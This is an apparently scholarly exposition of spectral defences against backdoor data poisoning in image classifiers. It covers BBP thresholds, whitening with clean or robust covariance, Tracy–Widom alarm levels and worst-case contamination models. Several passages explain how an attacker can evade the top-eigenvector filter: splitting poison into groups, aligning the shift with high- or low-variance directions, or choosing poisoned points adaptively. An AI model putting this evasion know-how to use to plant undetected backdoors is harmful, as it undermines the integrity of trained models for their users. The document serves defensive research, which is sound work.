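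Some backdoors are more fragile. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the filter, and after retraining the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 2%. This trigger was already less effective than most of the others before filtering. How many poisoned examples must remain for a backdoor to work depends on the trigger and the learner, and cannot be determined from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

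### Removing examples and recomputing the direction

Recomputing the eigenvector on the remaining examples and filtering again tends to fail when there is a single poisoned group, because the first pass removes much of the poison that made the direction detectable. After the cut at θ = 1, 158 of the remaining 4,875 images are poisoned. The spike strength has dropped to about 0.69, while the threshold has risen to 0.92 because there are fewer examples per feature. The new top eigenvector is therefore noise, and a second cut would remove clean and poisoned images at about the same rate. With a shift of 5σ, the spike strength after the first cut is even lower, about 0.49.

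Removing fewer images at a time can leave more poison behind. With a shift of 8σ, a single cut of 375 images removes nearly all the poison. If the defender instead removes ten images at a time and recomputes the direction after each step, the early steps remove almost nothing but poison, but the spike falls to the threshold when about 70 poisoned images are left. The procedure may stall slightly sooner because the remaining poisoned images are the ones with lower scores. The defender would do better to keep the first direction, which was computed with all 250 poisoned images present.

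Repeating the cut does help when a stronger direction hides the poison. Suppose two groups of 150 and 100 poisoned images are shifted by 8σ in perpendicular directions. Their spike strengths are about 1.8 and 1.2, so both produce outlier eigenvalues, but the top eigenvector responds almost entirely to the larger group. The first cut of 375 images removes nearly all of that group and about seven images from the other. The smaller group then determines the new top direction, and a second cut of the same size leaves only two or three of its images. Together, the two cuts also remove about 500 clean images. Alternatively, the entropy-weighted scores of Hayase and colleagues use several directions at once. Repetition can also help if a handful of extreme clean examples determines the first direction, because the first cut removes them.

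Zhong and colleagues also improve the direction, but without removing any examples. They estimate the distribution of the true values behind the noisy scores and use it to correct each score. For poisoning, there are only two true values, so a score well inside the clean group moves to the clean value and an ambiguous one moves part of the way. The corrected scores give a better direction, which gives better scores in the next round. Each round also corrects for the bias from reusing the same data. In simulations with 2,000 examples, 4,000 features and two groups of equal size, this method estimated both the labels and the direction more accurately than ordinary principal component analysis, and it gained most when the signal was weak. On genetic data from 2,504 people, with only 1,000 genetic markers per person, it reduced the error in the first four components from 0.34 to 0.18.

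The equations for the accuracy after each round also apply to a small poisoned group. In the idealized model, for the deer class at θ = 1 with ε known, the calculated gap between the groups grows from 1.65 to about 3.25, and removing 375 images then eliminates 83% of the poisoned ones instead of 37%. The method starts from the ordinary top eigenvector, so it needs a spike above the threshold. Its derivation also assumes noise of equal variance.

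### Which assumption matters most

The percentages above depend on Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions, on a single shift, and on a known number of poisoned examples.

The assumption that the features are Gaussian is probably the least important of these. Johnstone and Yang derive the overlap with Δ without it, and each score sums thousands of features, which tends to make the scores roughly Gaussian even if the features are not. A few features with very heavy tails could still make the cutoff inaccurate.

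A wrong guess for ε has a moderate effect. With a shift of 5σ, a defender who expects 125 poisoned images and removes 188 catches 44% of the poison, compared with 61% for the correct guess. A defender who expects 500 and removes 750 catches 76% but also removes about 560 clean images. Since the defender does not know which class the attacker chose, the algorithm removes the same number of images from every class. Even with the correct guess, it removes 3,375 clean images from the nine classes without poison.

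The single-shift assumption matters more, because an attacker can violate it on purpose by splitting the poison into groups, as in the m-way pixel attack.

But the assumption of equal variance matters most. Suppose the clean deer images vary strongly along one direction perpendicular to Δ, say because some show a whole animal and others only a head, and this variation produces a spike of strength 3.5. Suppose the data also contain 250 poisoned images with a shift of 8σ, almost all of which the filter would remove in the table above. Their spike strength is only 2.9, so they produce the second-largest eigenvalue. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that, in the limit, the eigenvector of one spike has no overlap with the direction of another. The filter therefore sorts the deer images by how much of the animal is visible, and it removes about 7% of the poisoned images, the same share as removing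 images at random.

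## Exact theory: unequal clean variances and the effect of whitening

Suppose that the features of a clean class have variance 100 in one direction and variance 1 in another, and that poisoning adds 25 to the second variance. The mixture then has variances 100 and 26, so the top eigenvector is the first direction. Poisoned and clean examples have the same distribution along that direction, so the top-direction filter does no better than chance. But with 250 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, an added variance of 25 corresponds to a shift of 23.5 clean standard deviations, so a histogram of the second coordinate alone would show two completely separate groups.

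More data would not help, because even in the true covariance matrix the largest clean variance is 100 and the variance along the poison direction is 26. The poison would have to add more than 99 to the variance along its direction to make it the top direction, which takes a shift of 46.7 standard deviations.

Hayase and colleagues found that this often happens in trained networks. In one case, 250 poisoned images, split into two groups, were indistinguishable from the clean ones along the top two directions.

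### Spikes on top of unequal variances

In two dimensions, comparing the variances is enough, but with thousands of features, sampling noise also spreads the clean eigenvalues into a bulk whose shape depends on all the clean variances. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, worked out when a spike separates from such a bulk. In their model, the true covariance matrix has many base eigenvalues with distribution H and a few spikes outside the range of H. For a poisoned class, H is the distribution of the clean variances. If Δ lies along a direction with clean variance t₀, the spike is α = t₀ + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖².

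The answer depends on the function

ψ(α) = α + γα · average of t/(α − t),

where the average is over the clean variances t. If its slope

ψ′(α) = 1 − γ · average of t²/(α − t)²

is positive, the sample covariance matrix has an eigenvalue that converges to ψ(α), outside the bulk. If the slope is zero or negative, the corresponding eigenvalue converges to a point in the bulk or on its edge. The second term of ψ(α) is the effect of sampling noise. Directions with variance below α push the sample eigenvalue up, directions with variance above α push it down, and those with variance close to α have the strongest effect. A spike therefore separates only if it is far enough from the clean variances. When every clean variance is 1, the condition reduces to |α − 1| > √γ, which is the BBP threshold again.

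One of Bai and Yao's examples has equal numbers of directions with variances 1, 4 and 10, and γ = 0.3. The bulk splits into two intervals, from 0.32 to 1.37 and from 1.67 to 18.00. A spike has to exceed 13.19 to produce an eigenvalue above both. A spike of 15 produces one at 18.65, while the eigenvalue from a spike of 6 falls inside the upper interval. A spike of 2 produces an eigenvalue of 1.55, in the gap between the intervals. In their simulation with 609 features, the eigenvalues from two spikes of this size ranked 406th and 407th.

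### Two variance levels in the deer class

Suppose that 90% of the 4,096 feature directions in the deer class have clean variance 1 and the other 10% have variance 10. With 250 poisoned images, γ is 0.78, and the slope condition for α above 10 is

0.78 · [0.9/(α − 1)² + 10/(α − 10)²] < 1.

This holds when α exceeds 12.8. The bulk edge is ψ(12.8) = 17.1, compared with 3.55 when all variances are 1. If Δ lies along a low-variance direction, the poison must therefore add a variance of 11.8 instead of 0.88 before its eigenvalue becomes the largest. The necessary shift rises from 4.4 to 16.1 standard deviations of the low-variance directions.

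The bulk also has a gap here, from 3.2 to 6.0. If the variances were equal, the top-direction filter would remove nearly all the poison for a shift of 8. With two variance levels and the same shift along a low-variance direction, the poison adds 2.9 to the variance along that direction, so α is 3.9 and the sample eigenvalue is ψ(3.9) = 4.35, in the middle of the gap. Its eigenvector still points largely towards Δ, but about 410 other eigenvalues are larger. The top eigenvector is mostly noise in the high-variance directions, so the filter again does no better than chance.

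A defender who plotted all the eigenvalues might notice a single one in the gap. But the variances of real features probably decline more gradually, with no gap, so the poisoned eigenvalue would lie among thousands of clean ones.

### Whitening with the true clean covariance

Whitening removes the differences in clean variance. The defender multiplies each example by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ now stands for the clean covariance matrix. This divides the coordinate along each eigenvector of Σ by the clean standard deviation in that direction. In the example at the start of this section, the variances 100 and 26 become 1 and 26, so the poisoned direction now has the largest variance.

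The shift becomes Σ^(−1/2)Δ, and its squared length is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. If the poisoned examples have the same scatter as the clean ones, the whitened class follows the equal-variance model exactly, with spike strength

θ = ε(1−ε)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

Whitening thus replaces ‖Δ‖²/σ² with ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, and the earlier formulas for the threshold, the overlaps and the share of poison removed still apply with this new θ. For the shift of 8 along a low-variance direction, θ is 2.9 and the filter works again. Scoring along the whitened shift separates the two groups by √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) standard deviations, the most any linear score can achieve.

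Whether the signal rises or falls depends on where Δ lies. Let pᵢ be the share of Δ's squared length along the i-th eigenvector of Σ, which has clean variance tᵢ. Then

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = ‖Δ‖² · Σᵢ pᵢ/tᵢ.

The natural baseline is the signal-to-noise ratio ‖Δ‖²/σ², where σ² is the average clean variance. Whitening raises this ratio if the weighted average of 1/tᵢ exceeds 1/σ², and lowers it if the average is smaller. *Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics* (Gavish, Leeb and Romanov, 2022) uses the same weighted average, τ, to measure how a signal aligns with the noise.

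If Δ has no special alignment, each direction gets about the same weight. The average of 1/t is never less than 1 divided by the average of t, so whitening never hurts. Leeb and Romanov (2018), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise*, proved that for such generic signals whitening increases a natural signal-to-noise ratio and improves the estimated principal components. In the two-level deer class, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.9 × 0.91, or about 1.7.

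Whitening can improve detectability by much more than this factor, because it also removes the high-variance part of the bulk that hid the spike. The next table gives the shift, in standard deviations of the low-variance directions, at which 250 poisoned images produce an eigenvalue above the whole bulk. The values follow from Bai and Yao's condition and the formula for θ.

| Direction of Δ | Without whitening | After whitening |
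|---|---|---|
| Low-variance directions only | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| No special alignment | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| High-variance directions only | 7.9 | 14.0 |

The last row is the case where whitening hurts. The shift is in a direction with variance 10, so whitening reduces it from 7.9 to 2.5, its size in standard deviations. Without whitening, the poison has an advantage because it adds to a variance that is already among the largest. Clean outliers have the same advantage, however, and could still mask the poison.

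An attacker would therefore aim for high-variance directions if they know that the defender whitens, and for low-variance ones if they know that the defender doesn't. A defender can also run both tests, in which case no shift longer than about 8.5 would escape both in this example. The attacker's best direction would then be a mixture with about 80% of its squared length in the high-variance part. An attacker may not be able to steer Δ this precisely, however, because the network's training determines how it represents the trigger.

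### Estimating the covariance from clean examples

So far we have assumed that the defender knows Σ exactly. More realistically, the defender might have a separate set of m examples known to be clean, and use their sample covariance matrix to whiten the suspect class. The threat model of Tran and colleagues does not include such a set.

Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, found the threshold for this procedure. Their setting was radar, sonar and similar applications, where an engineer can often record the noise before any signal arrives. Let y = d/m be the number of features per clean example, with y less than 1 so that the estimated matrix has an inverse. A spike produces a separate eigenvalue only if its strength after whitening with the true covariance exceeds

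(y + √(γ + y − γy)) / (1 − y).

When m is very large, y is close to zero and the threshold is √γ, as before. Σ does not appear in the formula. Applying the same invertible linear transformation to the suspect and clean examples leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so only the spike's strength relative to the noise matters.

Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, prove the same threshold without assuming Gaussian data. They work out the case γ = 0.2 and y = 0.5, with five suspect examples and two clean examples per feature. Compared with the case where Σ is known, the threshold rises from 0.45 to 2.55 and the bulk edge from 2.1 to 12.6.

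Most of this loss comes from the small eigenvalues of the estimated matrix. With two clean examples per feature, the smallest sample eigenvalue is about 0.086 when the true variance is 1. Whitening divides by this eigenvalue, which makes the variance in an ordinary direction look almost twelve times too large. Collecting more suspect examples helps little, since even an unlimited number would lower the threshold only from 2.55 to 2.41.

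The formula gives the following values for the deer class with 250 poisoned images and all 4,096 features. The last column gives the length, √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), that the shift must have after whitening with the true covariance.

| Clean examples m | Threshold for θ | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9.95 | 14.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.27 | 7.1 |
| 20,000 | 1.40 | 5.6 |
| 50,000 | 1.06 | 4.8 |
| Σ known | 0.88 | 4.4 |

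With 5,000 clean examples, whitening is hardly worthwhile. In the two-level class, a shift with no special alignment would need a length of 15.5, more than the 14.0 needed without whitening. With 10,000 clean examples, it would need only 7.4. Gavish and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the related task of recovering a low-rank signal from noise. Given enough noise-only samples, their method, which whitens with an estimated covariance, beats methods that ignore those samples. Its advantage was greatest with many dimensions and very unequal variances.

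CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 clean deer images, and a defender with 10,000 verified ones could train on those instead. Using fewer features is more practical. With 5,000 clean examples, a shift of 2.9 is enough for 256 features, compared with 14.8 for all 4,096, if the smaller representation preserves the shift.

Simulations support the formula at moderate sizes. Nadakuditi and Silverstein used 320 features and 960 noise-only samples, and varied the signal's strength and the number of samples that contained it. Their test had a false alarm rate of 1%, and below the predicted threshold it detected the signal about that often. They left open the case of fewer clean examples than features, where the estimated matrix has no inverse.

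### Whitening with the poisoned sample's own covariance

A defender without clean examples might whiten the class with its own covariance matrix. If n is greater than d, the sample covariance matrix S normally has an inverse, and after whitening it becomes

S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) = I.

Every eigenvalue is now exactly 1, however strong the poison was, and no direction is the top one.

The two groups remain separated after whitening with the true covariance of the mixture. If θ is the spike strength relative to the clean covariance, the scatter within each group then contributes 1/(1+θ) to the variance along the shift, and the distance between the groups contributes θ/(1+θ). For θ = 2.9, these are 0.26 and 0.74. The group means are still eight within-group standard deviations apart, but the total variance along the shift is 1, the same as in every other direction. The covariance matrix of the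 whitened data therefore does not reveal the separation, although a method that examined the shape of the distribution could in principle find it.

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to show that a defender needs to estimate the clean covariance in a way that the poison cannot distort. The paper studies federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on private data and a server combines their updates. Some clients may be malicious, and the server tries to exclude them by comparing the average representations that clients send.

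Their proof is a counterexample. The clean data have a small variance along one direction u and a large variance σ² in all others, and every poisoned example sits at the same point, a short distance out along u. The distance is large compared with the clean standard deviation along u, so the poison is easy to separate for anyone who knows where to look. The defender might proceed in two ways:

- Without whitening, the top eigenvector becomes nearly perpendicular to u as σ² grows. The poisoned examples then project close to the centre of the clean ones and get the lowest outlier scores, so the filter removes only clean data. In a class with the numbers of the deer example, the poisoned share would rise from 4.8% to 5.1%.
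- With the sample's own covariance, all directions are equivalent after whitening, and principal component analysis returns an arbitrary one. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and u is 1/4,096 on average.

The first failure is worse than removing examples at random, which would at least leave the poisoned share unchanged.

Partial contamination of the reference set does much of the same damage. If the defender whitens with a covariance matrix in which the poison has strength θ′, the variance along the shift falls from 1 + θ to (1 + θ)/(1 + θ′). In the example of 250 poisoned images with a whitened shift of 8, if an earlier step has removed half of them from the data used to estimate the covariance, the remaining 125 give θ′ = 1.5. The spike strength after whitening is then only 0.55, below the threshold of 0.88. Even if the covariance had no other error, the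 eigenvalue would disappear into the bulk if more than about 87 poisoned images remained in the reference data.

Whitening with the sample's own covariance can still help a detector that first reduces the data to a small number k of dimensions and combines several directions in its outlier score. In an ablation by Hayase and colleagues, such a detector removed 131 of the 250 poisoned images in the ordinary pixel attack without whitening, 203 when it whitened with the sample's own covariance, and 249 when it used a robust estimate of the clean covariance. Once all the variances are equal, the score is essentially the squared length of the whitened example, which is about k for a clean example. A strong shift can add up to (1−ε)/ε, or 20 here, to the squared length of a poisoned example, so the poison stands out when k is small. In 4,096 dimensions, chance variation in the squared length would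 hide a difference of 20. Squared length after whitening with the sample's own covariance also fails against weaker attacks. When 125 poisoned images carried two different periodic patterns as triggers, the detector caught none of them with this whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

Wang and colleagues also prove that robust whitening can work when clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian and the poisoned ones have less variance in every direction. After whitening with the robust estimate, the covariance matrix of the class is close to the identity plus ε(1−ε) times the rank-one matrix of the whitened shift. The error of the robust estimate is of order ε·log(1/ε). The spike is roughly proportional to ε, so the ratio of error to spike depends on ε mainly through the logarithm. The top eigenvector is therefore close to the whitened shift if √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) exceeds a constant times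 √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ < 1 bounds the poisoned variance relative to the clean one. With a large enough constant, the filter reduces the poisoned share from ε to a multiple of ε³, or of any higher power.

The BBP condition is much more sensitive to ε, since it requires ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ to exceed √γ/(ε(1−ε)). The two results are consistent because the theorem assumes at least on the order of d²/ε³ examples, which makes sampling noise negligible. The theorem doesn't apply with 5,250 examples and 4,096 features, where sampling noise is the main obstacle.

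A filter that misses even a small share of the poison may fail if training goes on long enough. Wang and colleagues tested existing defences, including robust whitening, on handwritten characters with 3% malicious clients over 12,000 rounds of training. Robust whitening delayed the backdoor longest, but the attack's success rate eventually approached 100% against all of them. Their method kept the success rate at 0.13% by training a second model only on the clients that pass the filter, stopping that training early, and consulting this model whenever the main one predicts the attacker's label.

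## Exact theory: choosing the threshold that signals poisoning

Suppose a defender computes the covariance matrix of a class with 5,000 images and 4,096 features, divides it by the clean variance σ², and finds a top eigenvalue of 3.640, slightly above the bulk edge of 3.629. An eigenvalue above the edge can indicate poison, but the edge is a limit for infinitely large data, and the top eigenvalue of a finite clean class sometimes exceeds it. The defender therefore needs a threshold that clean classes exceed only rarely, say 5% of the time.

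### The Tracy–Widom law

Johnstone worked out how the largest eigenvalue varies when the data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. His centring and scaling constants, divided here by n so that they apply to the covariance matrix, are

μ = (√(n−1) + √d)² / n and w = (√(n−1) + √d) · (1/√(n−1) + 1/√d)^(1/3) / n.

If λ is the top eigenvalue, then (λ − μ)/w converges to the Tracy–Widom law of order 1. Tracy and Widom had found this law as the limit for the largest eigenvalue of a random symmetric Gaussian matrix. Its distribution function is

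F₁(s) = exp{−½ ∫ [q(x) + (x − s)q(x)²] dx}, with the integral running from s to infinity,

where q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³ and behaves like the Airy function for large x. In practice, a defender only needs a table of its values. The mean is −1.21 and the standard deviation 1.27. The 95% quantile is 0.98 and the 99% quantile 2.02.

For n = 5,000 and d = 4,096, μ is 3.629 and w is 0.0083. The 95% alarm level is 3.629 + 0.98 × 0.0083 = 3.637, and the 99% level is 3.646. The top eigenvalue of a clean class is typically about 3.619, give or take 0.011, and it reaches 3.640 about 3% of the time. Subtracting the class mean reduces the effective number of examples by one, which changes these levels by less than 0.001.

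The standard deviation of the top eigenvalue is only 0.3% of its value, whereas the sample variance along a direction fixed in advance has a standard deviation of 2%. Johnstone gives a short argument for why the top eigenvalue varies so little. The density of eigenvalues falls to zero at the edge like a square root, so the number of eigenvalues within a distance x of the edge is of order d·x^(3/2). The top eigenvalue is where this number is about 1, which is at a distance of order d^(−2/3) from the edge.

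The Tracy-Widom approximation works even for tiny data sets. *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (Ma, 2012) shows that slightly different constants reduce the error from order d^(−1/3) to order d^(−2/3) when n and d are comparable. In 40,000 simulated data sets with only two examples and two features, the top eigenvalue fell below the predicted 95th percentile 95.3% of the time. For the deer class, the new constants change μ by only 0.00002.

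### Testing many classes

A defender who does not know which class the attacker chose has to test them all. With ten clean classes and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. With 1,000 clean classes, about 50 would set off the alarm. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of classes, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the tests are not independent.

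| Classes tested | False alarms per class | Tracy–Widom quantile | Alarm level | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.98 | 3.637 | 4.6σ |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.42 | 3.649 | 4.7σ |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.67 | 3.668 | 4.9σ |

The last column, calculated from the formula for the outlier's position, gives the shift at which adding 250 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones would produce an outlier at the alarm level for a class of that size. The BBP threshold corresponds to a shift of 4.4σ.

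If the model were right, correcting for multiple testing across 1,000 classes would raise the threshold only slightly, because the upper tail of the Tracy–Widom law shrinks very fast, roughly like exp(−⅔s^(3/2)).

### Near and below the BBP threshold

The power of a test is the probability that it flags a poisoned class. Below the BBP threshold, the top eigenvalue behaves as it does in a clean class, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects only 5% of poisoned classes, no better than flagging classes at random.

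Above the threshold the power tends to 100%, but in a finite class it rises gradually. The outlier's height above the bulk edge is (θ − √γ)²/θ, in units of σ². With 250 poisoned images, this height reaches w only when θ exceeds the threshold of 0.88 by about 0.09. Closer to the threshold, noise in the top eigenvalue makes it hard to separate detectable from undetectable poisoning. Baik and colleagues found that for complex data the limiting law changes exactly at the threshold, so the top eigenvalue carries some information there.

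The other eigenvalues carry information below the threshold too. Nadakuditi and Silverstein had called the threshold a fundamental limit of detection from sample eigenvalues, but Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, consider this overly pessimistic. They studied Gaussian data with one spike and asked how well any test based on the eigenvalues could do. The likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed eigenvalues with and without the spike, depends mainly on the sum

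Σᵢ ln(z − λᵢ), with z = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

The number z is where the formula for an outlier would put the spiked eigenvalue. Below the threshold no eigenvalue separates, but the spike still disturbs the bulk slightly, and the sum collects these small changes. If r = θ/√γ is the spike strength as a fraction of the threshold and α is the false alarm rate, the best possible power when σ² is unknown is

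1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − √(−½[ln(1 − r²) + r²])),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If σ² is known, the second r² drops out. The table evaluates the formula for 250 poisoned images and 5% false alarms.

| Shift | r | Top eigenvalue | Best test, σ² unknown | Best test, σ² known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1σ | 0.50 | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 3.9σ | 0.80 | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 4.2σ | 0.90 | 5% | 16% | 23% |
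| 4.4σ | 0.99 | 5% | 33% | 40% |

Onatski and colleagues found that the likelihood ratio test comes close to these values. The power approaches 100% as r approaches 1, but stays below 100% for any fixed r below 1, however large the data set. From such a test, the defender could at most learn that a class is suspicious, not which images are poisoned, because the top eigenvector has no overlap with Δ below the threshold.

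### Errors in the assumed clean variances

The alarm level of 3.637 is only 0.2% above the bulk edge, so the defender must know the clean variances very accurately. If the estimate of σ² is 0.5% too low, nearly half of all clean classes set off the alarm. If it is 1% too low, about 96% do.

Unequal variances are harder to deal with than an unknown overall scale. Ma suggests estimating the scale σ² by the average eigenvalue, which for this class averages over 20 million squared numbers and has an error of about 0.03%. But suppose half the feature directions have variance 0.9 and half have 1.1, so that the average is still 1. Bai and Yao's formula then puts the bulk edge at 3.668 instead of 3.629. The new edge equals the alarm level for 1,000 classes in the table above, and a defender who used 3.637 would get a false alarm from almost every clean class. In real features the variances differ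 by far more than 10%.

The Tracy–Widom law still holds when the clean variances are unequal. *Tracy-Widom Distribution for the Largest Eigenvalue of Real Sample Covariance Matrices* (Lee and Schnelli, 2014) proves this for a large class of clean covariance matrices, provided the data are Gaussian or have independent features with light tails. But the centring and scaling constants now depend on all the clean variances, which the defender does not know.

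Tests that use all the eigenvalues are even more sensitive. John's test, a classical test for equal variances, measures how widely the sample eigenvalues spread around their average. *On the sphericity test with large-dimensional observations* (Wang and Yao, 2013) corrects it for high dimensions and for non-Gaussian data with a finite fourth moment. A spike at 90% of the BBP threshold raises the test statistic by 0.4 standard deviations. In the example with variances of 0.9 and 1.1, the unequal variances raise it by 25 standard deviations, which would hide any effect of the poison.

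Dobriban (2016), in *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations*, warns that tests which assume equal variances can exceed their intended false-alarm rate, and constructs tests for a general clean spectrum. In his simulations, these new tests detected spikes below the threshold with high power when the clean variances were widely spread. This is encouraging because the variances of network features are also widely spread. However, the defender must supply the shape of the clean spectrum or estimate it from data that may already contain poison.

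*Spectrum Is Not Enough*, the October 2026 paper on private learning, measured how badly the standard edge fits trained networks. In its simulations, a test with a safety margin detected spikes at an amplitude of about 0.7, compared with 0.551 in theory (the strengths of 0.96 and 0.44 given earlier). The second eigenvalue of the simulated data, which should lie at the bulk edge, was within 1% of the predicted value. In 15 real covariance matrices, from five image collections at three depths of a small network, the second eigenvalue was 5.3 to 73 times the predicted edge.

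A threshold set at that edge would have flagged all 15 as poisoned, although the data was clean. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is not a reliable sign either, since it ranged from 1.13 to 25.5. Nobody can therefore say how often clean data would exceed the threshold on real networks.

### Large eigenvalues without poison

Even a perfect estimate of the bulk would not be enough to identify poisoning, because natural groups within a clean class can also produce outliers. Suppose a fifth of the deer photographs show snow, which shifts their average representation. The group adds 0.2 × 0.8 times the squared shift to the variance, so a shift of only 2.4σ produces an outlier, compared with 4.4σ for the 250 poisoned images. Natural groups are often much larger than a poisoned one, so they can produce outliers with smaller shifts.

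Johnstone tested the fourth eigenvalue of a set of speech recordings by treating the three largest as spikes and comparing the fourth with the largest eigenvalue of clean data with three fewer dimensions. The true false alarm rate of this test is no higher than the nominal one. The fourth eigenvalue was 3,447 on the scale he used, and the 99% level was 1,768. The same argument applied to every eigenvalue down to the twelfth. The recordings came from about 50 speakers, so differences between voices may explain some of this.

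The same procedure could detect one more outlier eigenvalue than a clean class has, but only if the defender knew how many a clean class has. Otherwise, a significant eigenvalue shows only that the class has some structure.

### Alarm levels from the data themselves

A defender can set the threshold without assuming a form for the clean spectrum by scrambling the data to destroy any common direction and measuring the top eigenvalue afterwards. The classical version, parallel analysis, shuffles each feature's values among the examples separately. This preserves each feature's variance but breaks the correlations between features. The defender repeats the shuffle many times and flags the data if the original top eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

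Shuffling fails when the differences in noise between examples vary from feature to feature. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, show this with a matrix that contains a single true component. Parallel analysis found one component when the noise was even, but eleven when the lower left of the matrix was the noisiest part and the upper left the least noisy. Shuffling the entries within each column mixed noisy entries with quiet ones, so the shuffled data no longer had the same noise pattern as the original.

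Their alternative leaves every entry in place and flips its sign with probability one half. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, flipping signs does not change their distribution, even if every entry has a different variance. The original matrix is therefore one more draw from the same distribution as the flipped copies. With T flipped copies, the probability that the test statistic for clean data exceeds the statistics for all the copies is at most 1/(T + 1). This bound holds for any n and d, without a Tracy–Widom approximation.

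A 5% false alarm rate requires 19 copies. For ten classes, the corrected rate of 0.5% requires 199 copies per class, which is still manageable. For 1,000 classes, the corrected rate of 0.005% requires 19,999 copies per class, or about 20 million computations of a top singular value, although the defender could presumably extrapolate from fewer copies.

Correlated features are a more serious problem, and neither method solves it. The cloud of deer images, with variance 3 in both coordinates and covariance 1, has true eigenvalues of 4 and 2. Shuffling or flipping removes the covariance, so both eigenvalues become 3, and the clean eigenvalue of 4 then looks like a signal. Hong and colleagues adapt sign flips to noise that is correlated within blocks of entries, for which the natural approach is to flip each block as a unit. But almost any two features in a network layer may be correlated, so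 the block would have to be the whole example, and flipping the sign of a whole example does not change the covariance matrix.

Another option is to fit the bulk. Hong and colleagues describe a method by Ke and colleagues that models the noise variances with a gamma distribution, estimates its parameters from the middle of the spectrum, and calculates the edge from the fit. A method by Landa and colleagues rescales the rows and columns of the data until the noise behaves as if it had equal variance, then uses the ordinary edge. Both methods adapt to the data better than a fixed formula does, but they still need a recognizable boundary between the bulk and the outliers, which spectra that decline gradually may not have. The shape of the spectrum also affects detection power. In *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, the spike needed to produce an outlier was 0.52 times the largest clean variance when the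 variances were equal, and about 2.2 times when they followed a power law.

Whitening with a separate set of clean examples corrects for correlations and also cancels large variance from natural groups, such as those defined by snow or pose. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, showed that for Gaussian data the largest eigenvalue after this whitening also approximately follows a Tracy–Widom law, with an error of order d^(−2/3). The alarm threshold then depends only on the number of features and the sizes of the clean set and the set being tested.

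This remedy is the best justified, but it needs a lot of clean data. Even with 10,000 clean examples, the necessary shift is well above its value for a known covariance. The clean set must also contain the same mixture of natural groups as the suspect set. If snow is more common in the suspect photographs than in the clean ones, the defender again gets a false alarm.

### Removing a fixed share instead

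The top-direction filter needs no threshold for signaling poisoning because it removes the same number of examples from every class, whatever the eigenvalues are. In the example with 250 poisoned images, it removes 7.5% of the images in each clean class.

If the alarm were well calibrated, testing before filtering would discard much less clean data. With the ten-class correction, the chance of removing anything from a clean class would be at most 5%. The defender would also give up little protection, because at a shift of 4.7σ, where the alarm begins to respond, the filter removes only about 40% of the poison. With real features and a badly calibrated alarm, however, every class may test positive, and the defender would then filter all of them, just as without the test.

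The 7.5% of images that the filter removes from a clean class are the ones farthest out along the direction of greatest variance, not a random sample. If 250 of the deer photographs show snow and their representations are shifted by 8σ, the equal-variance calculation applies to them as it does to poison, and the filter removes nearly all of them. The retrained network would then be trained on almost no examples of deer in snow.

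## Worst-case guarantees: when the attacker chooses every poisoned point

The exact theory treats each poisoned example as a random draw, with a common shift Δ plus noise of a known form. A real attacker who knows the training data and method could instead train a copy of the network, compute the representations of thousands of candidate images and submit only the 250 that best suit the attack. Worst-case theory bounds the damage from any such choice.

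### What the attacker may do

Huber's 1964 model is the mildest of the standard models. The data are independent draws from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker chooses before seeing the sample. The spiked model is the special case in which Q is P shifted by Δ.

In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects all n clean examples after they are drawn, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. An attacker who looks at the deer images and then adds trucks falls between the two models, because they see the sample but delete nothing. Any guarantee under strong contamination also covers this attacker.

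Even Huber's attacker can cause an error in the estimated mean that more data cannot remove. Suppose the defender knows only that the clean features have variance at most σ² in every direction. One clean distribution that fits this description has all its points at zero. Another has a fraction ε of its points at distance σ/√ε along some direction and the rest at zero, which gives it a variance just under σ² and a mean of length σ√ε. If the first is the true distribution, an attacker can add points that make the data look exactly like the second. The defender cannot tell the two cases apart, so any estimate of the mean has an error of order σ√ε in at least one of them.

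This limit depends on the attacker being free to choose the shape of the poison. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can draw poison only from shifted copies of the clean distribution. For a broad class of distributions, a defender with enough data can then estimate the mean to any accuracy. The spiked model restricts the attacker in the same way when it gives the poison the same scatter as the clean data.

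### The filter

Discarding obvious outliers does little to help a defender estimate the mean of a contaminated class in 4,096 dimensions. A typical clean example lies 64σ from the class mean, so 250 poisoned points could lie just as far away without standing out. If they all lay in the same direction, they would move the mean by 3.0σ.

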